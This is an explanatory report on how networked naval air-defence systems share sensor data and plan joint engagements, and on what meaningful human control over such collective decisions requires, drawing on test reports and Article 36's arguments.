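# Meaningful human control over collective decisions by military AI systems at sea

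## What it means for several naval AI systems to decide together

Navies defend ships at sea with radars, computers and weapons linked across several vessels, some of which now carry no crew. Software combines the sensor data, ranks the threats, and recommends or carries out a response. The result can be a collective decision, meaning a choice that several systems, or systems and people, make together.

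Meaningful human control is the disputed requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power to direct a use of force and answer for it. A person at a console who cannot tell what the machine is doing, or cannot act before it fires, does not meet this requirement. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the phrase to the campaign group Article 36, which introduced it in 2013. Most of the argument since then has concerned single weapons. A network of ships raises the further question of who controls a decision that no single system or person makes.

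### One contact, from detection to reassessment

An example task group consists of a destroyer, a frigate and an uncrewed vessel. The uncrewed vessel carries a radar and a radio receiver and sails 20 km ahead of the other two, towards the enemy. Several anti-ship missiles approach a few metres above the waves. The defence follows a sequence that has changed little in decades. A US Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists the steps as detection; tracking and identification; threat evaluation and weapon pairing; engagement; and assessment of the result.

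A crew fights its ship from the operations room, which the US Navy calls the combat information center. In the US Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated and fairly old instruction sheet, the central figure is the tactical action officer, who represents the captain in the use of weapons and usually has the authority to release them. A watch officer keeps the room running. A tracking supervisor is responsible for the accuracy of the contact data and operates the data link, the radio network over which ships and aircraft exchange tracks and orders. A weapons coordinator passes firing orders to the missile and gun teams. The comparable British officers are the principal warfare officer and the air warfare officer. None of these people is aboard the uncrewed vessel, so its sensor data has to reach an operations room elsewhere.

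The first sign of a missile may be pulses from its homing radar. The uncrewed vessel's receiver picks them up, and software compares them with a library of known emitters. An officer has little to do at that moment. The watch officer contributed earlier, by making sure that the crew had set the sensors for the threat they expected.

Software then joins successive detections into a track, the system's running record of one object's position, motion and presumed identity, and sends it to both warships. The record can be wrong even when the object is real. After exercises in early 2017, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that a warship's sensors had shown two tracks for one target and had put targets in the wrong place. In a preliminary analysis, it attributed the errors partly to crew training in aligning and monitoring the radars. In the task group, a duplicate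 track would look like another missile, and another interceptor might be fired at it. Operators can correct or drop a track if they notice that it is wrong.

The ships use IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment to help identify aircraft. It sends a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A missing reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because an airliner with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either. Software can combine the missing reply with the object's speed, height and emissions to propose an identity, which an officer may accept, change or leave undecided.

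The next step is to rank the threats and match weapons to them, which engineers call threat evaluation and weapon assignment. A missile forty seconds from the frigate ranks above one that will pass well behind the ship. The software may propose an interceptor for the first and a decoy for the second, and an officer may reorder the list or pick another weapon. One ship can do this for itself, or a group of ships can compute a single assignment for all their weapons.

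The U.S. Navy's *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a training scenario from a course for weapons technicians, shows how much of the firing decision older practice left to one officer. An aircraft approaching a cruiser switches its radar from searching to following a single target, a sign that it is about to launch a weapon. The tactical action officer judges under the rules of engagement that the aircraft has hostile intent, chooses a surface-to-air missile, and authorises "batteries release" after the computer has calculated where the missile and the aircraft should meet. The ship's sensors then confirm the kill. Machines supply information at every step, but a person makes each judgement and has minutes to deal with a single aircraft.

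Defending against several missiles at once is harder because reassessing one target affects how the targets are ranked. The software estimates from the radar picture whether a target is gone, and an officer must either fire at it again or keep the interceptor for the next one.

### Approval mode, veto mode and the decision aid

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine performs, from offering information to acting unaided. It can differ from step to step. For example, a ship may track targets automatically but fire by hand. Two arrangements matter most at the moment of firing. In approval mode, the system acts only after a person consents, which many writers call having a human "in the loop". In veto mode, the system acts unless a person, described as "on the loop", stops it in time.

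One installation can offer both. DOT&E describes the Ship Self-Defense System on US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships as linking search radars, electronic warfare equipment, missile launchers and a rapid-fire gun. According to the U.S. Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the Ship Self-Defense System either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the attacker or launches decoys. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that British ships also carry, has an automatic mode in which it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, as Watts told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. This automatic mode counts as veto mode only while someone is watching and could still stop the gun.

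People still have a role in automatic firing because crews set its terms beforehand. The American specification describes how they enter "doctrine" into the combat system (*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*) to select and adjust its automated reactions. A crew might permit automatic fire only at tracks above a certain speed and inside a certain sector. A contributor to War on the Rocks argues similarly that meaningful human control need not mean a person pressing a button at the last stage, since human judgement can enter during development, testing or fielding. This argument holds to the extent that the people who wrote the rules foresaw the situation. A group of ships adds a difficulty, because the destroyer's crew and the frigate's crew may each have entered sensible rules that work badly together, and neither crew has tested the combination.

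A decision aid is software that assesses a situation or recommends an action to a person. US policy, as Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, records a panel at which the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguished decision-making from decision-support systems by their connection to a weapon. Software is a decision-making system if it can carry the process through to the use of force, whether or not a human is in the loop, and a decision-support system if a person must turn its output into action. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* puts more weight on how a force chooses to operate the equipment, and gives the example of a drone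 that could complete an attack alone but whose operators reportedly must approve each strike. On Klonowska's test, the Ship Self-Defense System is a decision-making system even in approval mode, because it is connected to the weapons. If the category depends on the chosen mode instead, it changes whenever the crew changes the setting.

Neither test measures how much a recommendation can influence the outcome when a person fires. Suppose the task group's software marks one of six tracks as the most urgent and proposes an interceptor. The officer who approves has chosen among options that the software selected and ordered. Every display in the room may use the same track data, in which case a second screen adds no independent evidence. If the software ranked a real missile too low, nothing prompts the officer to look for it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite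 evidence against it, makes this worse.

Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at Thales, observed on the panel that people can often catch errors in software that detects objects, because several people handle its output, but have much less opportunity to do so when a machine selects actions. Klonowska went further, arguing that human and machine influence on such a decision become impossible to separate. Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research institute TNO, suggested displaying the advantages and drawbacks of several courses of action instead of the top-scoring one, though he conceded that users may have no time to read them. These are expert opinions, not measurements, but they are consistent with how such systems are built, since whoever compiles the list of options influences the choice.

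Decision aids can increase an officer's control as well as reduce it. An officer trying to follow six missiles unaided has little control, and a good ranking may make a deliberate choice possible. The problem arises when influence over the decision shifts to the aid while responsibility stays with the officer. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick insists that responsibility for an accepted recommendation "belongs entirely to the officer", but also warns that an operations room which relies on AI to correlate its tracks may cope badly when the AI fails. Babick is a retired naval officer who now works for a company that supplies such AI, so the warning runs against commercial interest. The two positions are in tension, because full responsibility presupposes that the officer could have judged the tracks without the tool.

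### How little time there is

The Earth's curvature hides a low missile from a ship's radar until it is close. Radio waves bend slightly downwards in ordinary air, and the usual approximation for the greatest distance at which a radar can see a target is

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres.

This gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km, for a radar at 20 m and a missile at 5 m. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in roughly 90 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s covers it in about 30 seconds.

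The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose the frigate wants to hit the missile at least 10 km away, with an interceptor that averages 700 m/s and so takes about 14 seconds to get there. The latest moment to fire is then about 44 seconds after the slower missile crosses the horizon, and about 5 seconds after the faster one does. Detection, tracking, identification, ranking, weapon choice and consent all have to fit inside that interval. Five seconds is too short for a person to assess the target and approve the shot in any serious sense. Veto mode helps little, because deciding whether to stop the shot requires the same assessment.

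Speed of this kind is one reason Bode and Watts call some human control over air defence "meaningless". They conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, based on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a study of incidents in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Air defence on land and at sea is the closest existing technology to the networks discussed here, though most of it is older automation.

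Pooling sensors gives officers more time to decide whether to fire, which is much of its appeal. If the uncrewed vessel has a 10 m mast and the missile flies over it towards the frigate, the vessel's radar detects the missile about 22 km away, when it is 42 km from the frigate. The frigate then has about 21 seconds from first detection to fire at the fast missile, instead of 5, and about 93 seconds instead of 44 for the slow one. But the fast missile is below the frigate's own horizon for the first 16 of those 21 seconds, so an officer who uses the extra time must rely on a track that nothing aboard the frigate can confirm.

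Real margins differ because the network uses up some of the gain and weather affects radar. The US National Academies therefore count the time for passing information and deciding across the force as part of the engagement cycle. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University, quoted by CIMSEC, warn that echoes from land, sea and rain can shorten detection ranges and break up tracks. Some layers of air instead carry radar beyond the normal horizon.

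### Three kinds of collective decision

**Pooled data with separate decisions.** The destroyer, the frigate and the uncrewed vessel share their tracks, and each captain decides what to shoot at. Authority looks clear because one officer decides each missile launch. But both captains rely on the shared tracks, so if the uncrewed vessel reports an airliner as a missile, both receive the same error, and their agreement may look like confirmation. The captains may also both fire at one missile and leave another alone, an outcome neither chose.

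Software can assign all the group's weapons to all the incoming missiles and present the plan to a commander for approval. This gives the commander power over the group's whole response, which captains deciding separately lack. However, rejecting one pairing may upset several others. If the destroyer is not to fire at the third missile, for example, the frigate must, and then another ship has to take the fifth. With seconds left, the commander may only be able to accept the plan or fall back on separate decisions by the captains. Someone also has to settle whether the group commander's consent is enough, or whether the frigate's captain may refuse the frigate's part.

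**Machines that reallocate tasks among themselves.** Suppose the uncrewed vessel also carries interceptors, and one of its launchers jams after the commander has approved the plan. Software on the frigate takes over the target without new approval from the commander. The commander approved a purpose and a first plan, but the new pairing of weapon and target comes from exchanges between machines.

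*The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, describes a simulator in which software agents pass tasks to one another through a network. An agent can request a task without knowing which other agent will perform it. The network picks the recipient, and engineers can substitute another agent without altering the one that made the request. The network can also hold an agent's output until a person approves it. People can therefore stay involved when machines reallocate tasks, but somebody must decide which of the many exchanges should wait for approval.

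In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software should count as an autonomous weapon system if it can fuse sensor data, select targets and direct weapons without further human intervention. Their evidence comes mainly from drone warfare in Ukraine, where software such as the Ukrainian system Delta already coordinates large numbers of drones. They expect targeting to become fully automated but do not report that it has. Their proposal would still help with the jammed launcher, because a rule that applies only to the interceptor does not cover the software that chose its target.

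Approving an attack by a group of systems would leave open how long the approval lasts. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives, and considers it unclear whether the original approval covers a search for the individual tanks. The same problem can arise at sea if a commander approves an attack on five vessels sailing together, they disperse among merchant ships, and the uncrewed craft divide the search between them. Each craft is still carrying out the approved task, but no person has looked at the ship it is about to select.

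## How ships' systems combine sensor data and plan a joint defence

A commander who approves a joint plan relies on tracks, and in a networked group many of them come from another ship's radar. How far the commander can trust them depends partly on what the ships send one another. With older data links, one ship works out where an aircraft is and what it probably is, then sends the finished track to the others. Newer networks carry the radar measurements themselves, and every ship works out the tracks from the same data. Much of the published engineering detail comes from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which designed much of the American equipment, so its performance figures are a developer's assessment of its own work.

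Even a single ship's radar tracks are the product of heavy selection. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002), an account of the US Navy's programme for coordinating air defence, describes a processor built for a ship's long-range radar. In crowded conditions, it reduced about 20 million samples from each turn of the antenna to some 4,000 echoes, and then to about 140 track updates. Before this, operators often turned down the radar's sensitivity to get rid of false echoes, and some threatening aircraft and missiles went undetected as a result. The processor gave crews a better picture, but its software discarded nearly all the raw data before anyone looked at a screen.

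### Link 11 and finished tracks

The US Navy has used Link 11, a radio data link, since the early 1960s. When several ships on the link can see the same aircraft, one of them reports it to the rest. Each ship's track of the aircraft has a quality score with seven levels. The first ship to report the aircraft keeps reporting it until it loses the track, or until its score has dropped by two levels and another ship's score is two levels higher.

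The score depended on how often a radar updated the track, not on how accurate the radar was. This was adequate while every ship had a rotating radar, but not after the first cruiser with Aegis joined the fleet in 1983. Aegis is the combat system of American cruisers and most American destroyers. Its original radar steers its beam electronically, so its tracks are more accurate and updated more often. Unless the Aegis ship detected an aircraft first, the protocol kept its better data off the link. The laboratory responded with a setting that caps the score a ship can give its own tracks. If crews cap the older ships at five and leave the Aegis ship at seven, the Aegis ship does the reporting. Crews were thus deciding, before any particular aircraft appeared, which ship's data the whole group would use.

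Duplicate tracks came mostly from misalignment. In the 1980s, ships knew their own positions only to within a few miles, and their rotating radars were often aligned slightly off true north. A one-degree error shifts the reported position of an aircraft 100 km away by about 1.7 km. Two ships watching the same aircraft would then report it in two places, and the link would carry two tracks.

Ships correct this misalignment through gridlock, in which every ship aligns its coordinates with those of a single reference ship. To calculate the correction, the software needs some aircraft that both ships are tracking, but it cannot easily tell which tracks match until it has made the correction. The laboratory's program first compared the whole pattern of tracks to get a rough alignment, then refined the result with a Kalman filter, a standard method of updating an estimate as measurements arrive.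 Lee and colleagues report at least 98% correct matches and fewer than 1% false ones. Even a few false matches matter, because each merges two aircraft into one track. If one is an airliner and the other a fighter, the merged track can carry the wrong identity for one of them.

The radio links were also less reliable than expected. Across 20 battle group operations, ships were reliably connected for an average of only 61% of the time. The gaps produced still more duplicates and left ships with conflicting data about the same tracks. Sending the data on several frequencies at once raised the average to 97%, but only among ships that had the new equipment. When a group with four such ships joined the much larger force assembled for the 1991 Gulf War, the older ships gained nothing and reduced the performance of the four. A later version linked the two kinds of network. Naval forces commonly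 mix older and newer equipment, particularly when allies operate together, so the quality of a group's shared picture may depend on its least capable member.

Identifying tracks was also difficult. Link 11 passes six possible identities, from "friend" through "unknown assumed enemy" to "hostile". Operators used to assign them by hand, judging IFF replies, position, course, speed and height for each of 100 to 300 tracks, most of them airliners. Two operators on different ships could reasonably disagree about an aircraft, and if it also had duplicate tracks, it could appear on the same screen as both hostile and unknown. In exercises in the 1970s, forces still often engaged their own aircraft or ships. Track numbers could also mislead people, as they did aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes* in 1988 before it shot down an Iranian airliner.

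### The Cooperative Engagement Capability

The laboratory conceived the Cooperative Engagement Capability, or CEC, in the early 1970s, and a prototype first went to sea in 1990. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), written by the laboratory's staff, describes the design. Each ship sends the others its unfiltered radar measurements of range, bearing and elevation, along with any IFF replies and, where the radar can measure it, the target's speed towards or away from the radar. This takes far more capacity than Link 11 has, so CEC uses its own radio, an antenna that points a narrow beam at one other ship at a time, and atomic clocks that keep all the ships synchronised to within microseconds. If a connection fails, every ship automatically calculates the same new transmission schedule and routes the data around the gap.

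A processor on each ship then aligns the measurements and combines them, giving the more accurate ones more weight. The simplest rule weights each measurement by one over its variance. Suppose the destroyer's radar puts a missile at 20,000 m with a typical error of 10 m, and the frigate's data, converted to the same reference point, put it at 20,040 m with a typical error of 30 m. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the combined estimate is 20,004 m, and its typical error is about 9.5 m. The less accurate radar reduces the error slightly and shifts the estimate by only 4 m. The method works this well only if the processor has the right error figures. If the frigate's radar had drifted out of alignment but the processor still listed its typical error as 10 m, the two readings would count equally and the estimate would be 20,020 m.

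Under this scheme, every ship can report without competing for the right to do so. Every processor runs the same algorithms on the same measurements, so all ships arrive at the same tracks with the same track numbers. If the frigate's radar loses the missile for a few seconds, the track continues on the other ships' data, whereas an older system would have extrapolated the missile's path and might not have found it again. However, networking multiplies false tracks. If ten ships each create one an hour, every ship sees ten an hour, so the designers had to add further filtering to reduce the rate.

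The next step is cueing. Suppose the uncrewed vessel is tracking a missile that the frigate has not yet detected. If the track meets threat criteria the frigate's crew have set, the frigate's radar automatically searches that spot with extra sensitivity, and may detect the missile well before an ordinary search would.

A ship can also fire using only another ship's data. CEC can use a remote radar to guide a Standard Missile-2, a long-range surface-to-air missile, for most of its flight, and then to point the beam that the missile homes on in its last few seconds. The frigate in the earlier example could therefore launch while the attacking missile was still below its own horizon. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* describes the process as "essentially transparent to the combat system operators". The paper means this as praise, with some reason, since CEC needed no additional operator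 and trials with a battle group found that it reduced the workload of the existing ones. But an officer who handles a remote track exactly like a local one may not notice that no sensor aboard the ship supports it. The display lists the contributing sensors, the track's history and the rules in force, which an officer can check in a minute but probably not in five seconds.

No ship is in charge of the tracks, but an operator on one ship, the "net control unit", starts and stops the network and can send out rules for identification and engagement that every other ship applies in the same way. The designers also planned for this unit to switch on a coordination function that would give each ship engagement recommendations calculated for the whole force. A captain who accepted such a recommendation would be making a local decision on terms that someone on another ship had set.

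### What the tests of CEC have found

The first firings took place near Puerto Rico in June 1994, against drones that mostly flew just above the sea behind heavy jamming. In the first engagement to use remote data, one Aegis cruiser fired at a drone using another's radar. The testers had made this run fairly easy by flying the drone high and stopping the firing ship from reporting its own measurements, so that it had to rely on the other ship's. In harder runs, almost all the missiles came within lethal distance of their targets. These results are good evidence that the guidance and the network worked, but weaker evidence about identification, because the crews were on a test range and expected drones.

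*Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* (Grant, 2002) describes a larger test in February 2001, in which 11 units tracked between 800 and 1,000 objects over an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles. Grant managed the CEC programme at the laboratory, but it was the Navy's operational testers who judged the ship version effective and suitable, without conditions, after that year's trials.

Much less is on record about the current versions. According to Kunstmann (2025), in *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a US Navy article, CEC is now aboard aircraft carriers, selected Aegis ships and early-warning aircraft, and the Marine Corps has a mobile ground version. The test reports do not support Kunstmann's claim that it provides "flawless coordination". DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* reports that testers took CEC to sea on a *Zumwalt*-class destroyer in December 2023 but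 could not evaluate how well the system distributed data, because equipment on a supporting unit failed. In March 2025 the cruiser USS *Chosin* and the destroyer USS *Mustin* practised tracking together over the network. Engineering problems aboard the *Chosin* cut the test short, but according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, the exercises still "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC". The details are not public. DOT&E also judged one recent Aegis software version not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability.

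DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) gives the latest published status of CEC testing. Maintenance and competing demands on the ship had prevented the planned tests aboard the carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford*. DOT&E had too little data to say whether the current CEC versions on *Ford*-class carriers, *Zumwalt*-class destroyers and ships with the recent Aegis build were effective or suitable. The Navy now expects to finish that testing in fiscal year 2028 and to begin operational tests of a successor version in 2027. CEC has been operational for two decades, and the lack of test data does not show that it fails in service. However, an officer who fires on a remote track from one of these versions relies on performance that independent testers have not yet been able to confirm.

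### Rules that a crew writes in advance

Accurate tracks don't determine what the system may do about them. On Aegis ships, crews enter doctrine beforehand as if-then rules called doctrine statements. A made-up example is "if a track is closing on the ship, flying below 100 m and faster than 250 m/s, is within 20 km, and has given no friendly IFF reply, then engage it". The "then" part can be milder, such as alerting an operator, so a single rule can set both the conditions for action and the level of automation. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires American combat system manuals to explain how doctrine affects the first response to "any normally expected threat".

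Two related American systems illustrate how much judgement such rules contain. In the late Cold War and after, the laboratory built an automatic identification system for aircraft carriers. Its database held the world's countries and commercial airways, and officers could write identification rules for any of them, with conditions on speed, height, closest approach and IFF replies. The software tried the rules in order until a track satisfied one. If a crew placed the rule for an airway above the rule for a threat sector that the airway crossed, the software could label an aircraft a probable airliner when the reverse order would have made it a suspect.

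The designers also had to allow for measurement error. With a threshold of 500 knots, the software might wait until a track reached 520 knots before treating it as fast, and until it fell below 480 before treating it as slow again. Without that margin, the software would keep changing the identity it assigned to an aircraft flying at about 500 knots.

In a test of identification software aboard the carrier USS *Forrestal*, five aircraft closed on the ship in ways that the software's rules defined as hostile. At one point the display showed four hostile tracks and one unknown in the threat sector. The unknown looked like a missed attacker, but it was an airliner, and the fifth attacker was late. Lee and colleagues suggest that a person judging that picture in combat would probably have been confused. They may well be right, but the software succeeded in a single scripted test, on a problem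 its rules had anticipated. The system later became the basis of identification in CEC.

The Ship Self-Defense System, which is separate from Aegis, has a more mathematical safeguard. Before it fires automatically, a track must exceed a quality threshold set in the engagement doctrine. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, define the starting quality of a track as

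quality = log₁₀ (1 / expected false tracks per hour).

A quality of 3 corresponds to one false track in 1,000 hours, and a quality of 6 to one in a million hours, or about 114 years. The designers wanted false engagements to occur less than once in the system's lifetime.

The quality changes as new echoes arrive. Each time the radar sees something close to where the target should be, the software estimates the chance that it is only a stray echo:

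P = 1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ

Here A is the size of the window in which the software expects the target, G is the size of the whole defended region, and N is the number of echoes in that region per scan. If the window is one ten-thousandth of the region and there are 100 echoes, the chance that at least one falls in the window at random is about 1%. With 1,000 echoes it is nearly 10%. An echo in a quiet area therefore raises the quality more than one in a cluttered area. A missed detection lowers it. When conditions allow, the threshold can be set lower, so that the system reacts sooner but with a greater risk of shooting at nothing.

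This calculation concerns only whether an object exists, so an airliner, which is a large, steady radar target, would score very well. The system uses the other conditions in the rules and IFF to judge whether the object is hostile. The Ship Self-Defense System therefore sends a last set of IFF queries before it fires, at least three if there is time, spaced so that one patch of poor radio reception cannot block them all. These queries protect a friendly pilot whose reply has faded, but they help less if the pilot's transponder has failed or the ship's own equipment is faulty. IFF faults preceded the US Navy's shooting down of one of its own fighters in December 2024.

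A network allows every ship to use the same rules. This removes one danger described earlier, that two crews write sensible rules which work badly together. But a badly drafted rule then causes every ship to misidentify the same aircraft at once, and no crew has a different rule that might lead it to object.

### When agreement adds nothing

Captains who rely on the same tracks may mistake their agreement for confirmation, and simple probability shows how far this can mislead them.

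Suppose that before any report comes in, a contact is as likely to be hostile as not, a prior of 50%. The destroyer's software then puts the probability of "hostile" at 80%. To move from even odds to 80%, the evidence must be four times as likely if the contact is hostile as if it is not. The frigate's software, starting from the same 50%, also arrives at 80%. If the two rest on independent evidence, the officer can multiply:

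odds of hostile = 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%.

But suppose both ships relied on the same radar pulse, which the uncrewed vessel had picked up and passed on. The second report adds no new evidence, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability is still 80%. The chance that the contact is harmless is 20% instead of 6%. An officer who was willing to fire at 90% would fire if the reports were independent, but should wait if they share a source. The error from counting repeated reports as independent grows with the size of the group. Five ships that repeat one piece of evidence would appear to give odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

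Double counting means treating the same evidence as if it came from independent sources. It happens easily on a link that carries finished tracks, because those tracks do not list the evidence behind them. For example, a frigate may receive a "hostile" label from a destroyer, mark its own track to match, and report it. The destroyer's crew then see a second ship that agrees with them, although the frigate has added no new evidence. Link 11 limits the problem by allowing only one ship to report each aircraft, but double counting can still happen through duplicate tracks or voice radio.

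CEC largely avoids double counting positions because each measurement enters the calculation once, with a known source. Inferences about identity, however, can still be counted more than once. In 2002 CEC distributed only radar and IFF data, and Grant acknowledges that crews often had to infer that an aircraft was a threat because it was not a known friend and was flying suspiciously. When every ship applies the same rule to the same data, they all reach the same answer, so an officer who asks three other ships for confirmation gets no independent evidence.

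Separate measurements can also mislead in the same way. Two radars may both be perfectly accurate about an airliner with a dead transponder that is descending towards the group. More radar data will fix its position better and do nothing about the mistake, because the suspicious behaviour is real and only its interpretation is wrong. There is a standard formula for the general effect. If each of *n* sensors has error variance σ² and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

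σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each sensor has a typical error of 40 m and the sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.25, combining four sensors reduces the error to about 26 m, compared with 20 m if the errors were independent. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot reduce it below 20 m.

Evidence of a different kind can help identify aircraft. Grant proposed adding precise receivers that recognise an aircraft by its radar emissions, high-resolution radars that view it from several angles, and signals intelligence. This new evidence is hard to attach to the right track, and attaching a hostile emission to an airliner near its real source would be worse than having no emission data. The receivers then on American ships measured bearings too coarsely for software to match an emission to a radar track in real time with confidence. Grant warned that poorer data could corrupt the shared picture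 if the fusion methods were not good enough.

The systems described so far rely on geometry, statistics and rules that people wrote. Newer AI could be used at many points, and *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* matches AI methods to 28 functions between finding a target and assessing the result. The earlier point about shared evidence also applies to these methods. Two image classifiers trained on the same pictures may well make the same mistakes, even if they run on different ships and use images from different cameras.

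### Assigning weapons, and what a veto costs

Once the group has a list of threats, software can work out which ship should shoot at which. The usual aim is to minimise the total value of the threats that survive:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Vᵢ is the importance of stopping threat *i*, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon *j* would destroy it. The product covers only the weapons assigned to that threat and gives the probability that they all fail to destroy it. There are about 60 million ways to assign each of ten weapons to one of six threats, so a commander cannot check the answer by going through the alternatives.

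People supply the values. A missile heading for a carrier might have a V of 10, and one heading for empty sea a V close to 0. In the American planning system that Lee and colleagues describe, the joint commander keeps a prioritized list of places and forces to defend. Setting these priorities is one of the clearest points at which a person steers the joint plan, and there is usually time to think about them because they are set before the attack.

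The formula multiplies the miss probabilities together, which assumes that the shots are independent. Shots from ships that share a track are not. Suppose two ships each have an 80% chance of hitting a missile. If their shots are independent, both miss 4% of the time. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared track is so wrong that neither ship can hit. If each ship's overall chance of hitting is still 80%, both miss about 11% of the time. A plan based on the formula may therefore look safer than it is, just as two reports can look more convincing than they are when they are not independent.

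An example with two ships and two threats shows what a joint plan gains and how a veto affects it. The destroyer (ship A) and the frigate (ship B) each have one shot. The threats, T1 and T2, matter equally, so the formula gives the expected number of surviving threats. The destroyer would hit T1 with probability 0.9 and T2 with probability 0.6. The frigate would hit T1 with probability 0.8 and T2 with probability 0.3.

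| Plan | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| Destroyer fires at T1, frigate at T2 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 |
| Destroyer fires at T2, frigate at T1 (the swap) | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |
| The swap, but the frigate's officer vetoes | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| The same veto, with the destroyer moved to T1 in time | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |

The destroyer is better than the frigate against both threats, and the obvious plan sends it against the one it is more likely to hit. Swapping the targets is better for the group because the frigate is nearly useless against T2. But to an officer in the destroyer's operations room, the swap looks like a mistake because it gives up a 90% chance of a hit for a 60% one. The officer also needs the frigate's figures to judge the plan. Without them, the officer can only trust the software or reject a correct plan.

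If the frigate's officer vetoes the frigate's shot after the swap, the expected number of survivors rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Under the obvious plan, the same veto raises it only from 0.8 to 1.1. Without a veto, the swap is the better plan, but it is more fragile because it depends on both ships firing as planned. If there is no time to reassign the destroyer, the swap remains better only while the chance of a veto is below 40%, the point at which both plans leave 0.92 survivors on average. If the destroyer can always switch to T1 in time, the swap is never worse than the obvious plan, whether or not the frigate's officer vetoes the shot.

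The deadline for a local veto is therefore the moment the destroyer fires at T2. Refusing before then puts the group at some disadvantage, but it can still adapt. Once the destroyer has fired its only shot, the frigate's refusal leaves T1 unopposed. It would be sensible to collect every ship's consent before the first launch, but there might not be time against the faster missile in the earlier example, which left the frigate between 5 and 21 seconds.

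The table also doesn't show the reason for the veto. If the frigate's launcher has jammed, the software is right to move the destroyer to T1. But if the frigate's officer believes that T1 is an airliner, the software would respond to the veto by ordering another ship to shoot at the same aircraft, and would record this as an improvement from 1.4 to 1.1. In that case T1 should have a threat value of zero, and no ship should fire at it. The system needs separate commands for "not from this ship" and "not at this target", and the second has to reach the whole group before anyone else fires.

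The US Navy has already taken an aid of this type to sea. The prototype that Lee and colleagues describe ranked threats to the whole battle group and recommended a schedule of shooters, based on the required probability of a kill, the earliest possible intercept, and how many engagements each ship already had in hand. After a six-month deployment aboard the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, the Navy asked for more prototypes. The request shows that officers found the aid useful, but not whether they could tell a good schedule from a bad one in the time they had. The arithmetic above suggests they would have needed the other ships' figures to do that.

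## Arguments about what meaningful human control requires of a group of systems

An officer can approve a joint plan without having the other ships' figures. Whether that approval counts as meaningful human control depends on which account one accepts. Most people who developed these accounts had single weapons in mind, and some of their requirements become unclear when several machines and officers share a decision.

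### Article 36 and the individual attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasted this promise with a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence. According to the note, it would be only "a small technical step" from an uncrewed aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on the basis of its own sensors or shared information, and such an attack could be legal. Naval networks exist to share information, so the note's example was already close to a collective decision.

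Article 36 set out three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to individual attacks, and control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that each need separate, timely thought.

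Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, says that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else, is not in control. It discusses artillery shells that search an area and attack the first object with a certain heat signature, which could be a tank, a tractor or a school bus. A commander who chooses a small area and a short search should know what else is there. The memorandum also notes that a weapon's sensor, computer and launcher may be in different places, joined by communications links. This would be the case when a frigate fires at a target tracked by an uncrewed vessel.

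Three years later, Article 36 (2016) addressed what counts as one attack. Richard Moyes, its managing partner, accepted that an attack may consist of several strikes on several objects, but argued that it must have some boundary in space, time or concept, and that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. He feared that, with greater autonomy, the word "attack" would come to cover whole operations. The paper also allows the information behind an attack to come from many people and machines, provided that an understanding of the aim, the technology and the surroundings comes together "at some point" in an informed judgement.

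A networked group may fail this last condition. When captains decide separately, each can in principle combine the three kinds of understanding for one ship's shot. Under a joint plan, the group commander knows the aim, the designers know how the software ranks its options, and the frigate's officer may be the only person who has noticed that a contact is behaving like an airliner. No single person then has all three kinds of understanding when the ships are about to fire.

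How one counts attacks also matters. In the earlier case of the jammed launcher, the commander's original approval covers the change of ship if the defence against the whole raid counts as one attack. If each incoming missile calls for a separate attack, the change needs a new approval, and there may be no time to get one. Counting the whole defence as one attack seems reasonable, because the raid lasts a few minutes and nearly everything flying low and fast towards the ships is a missile.

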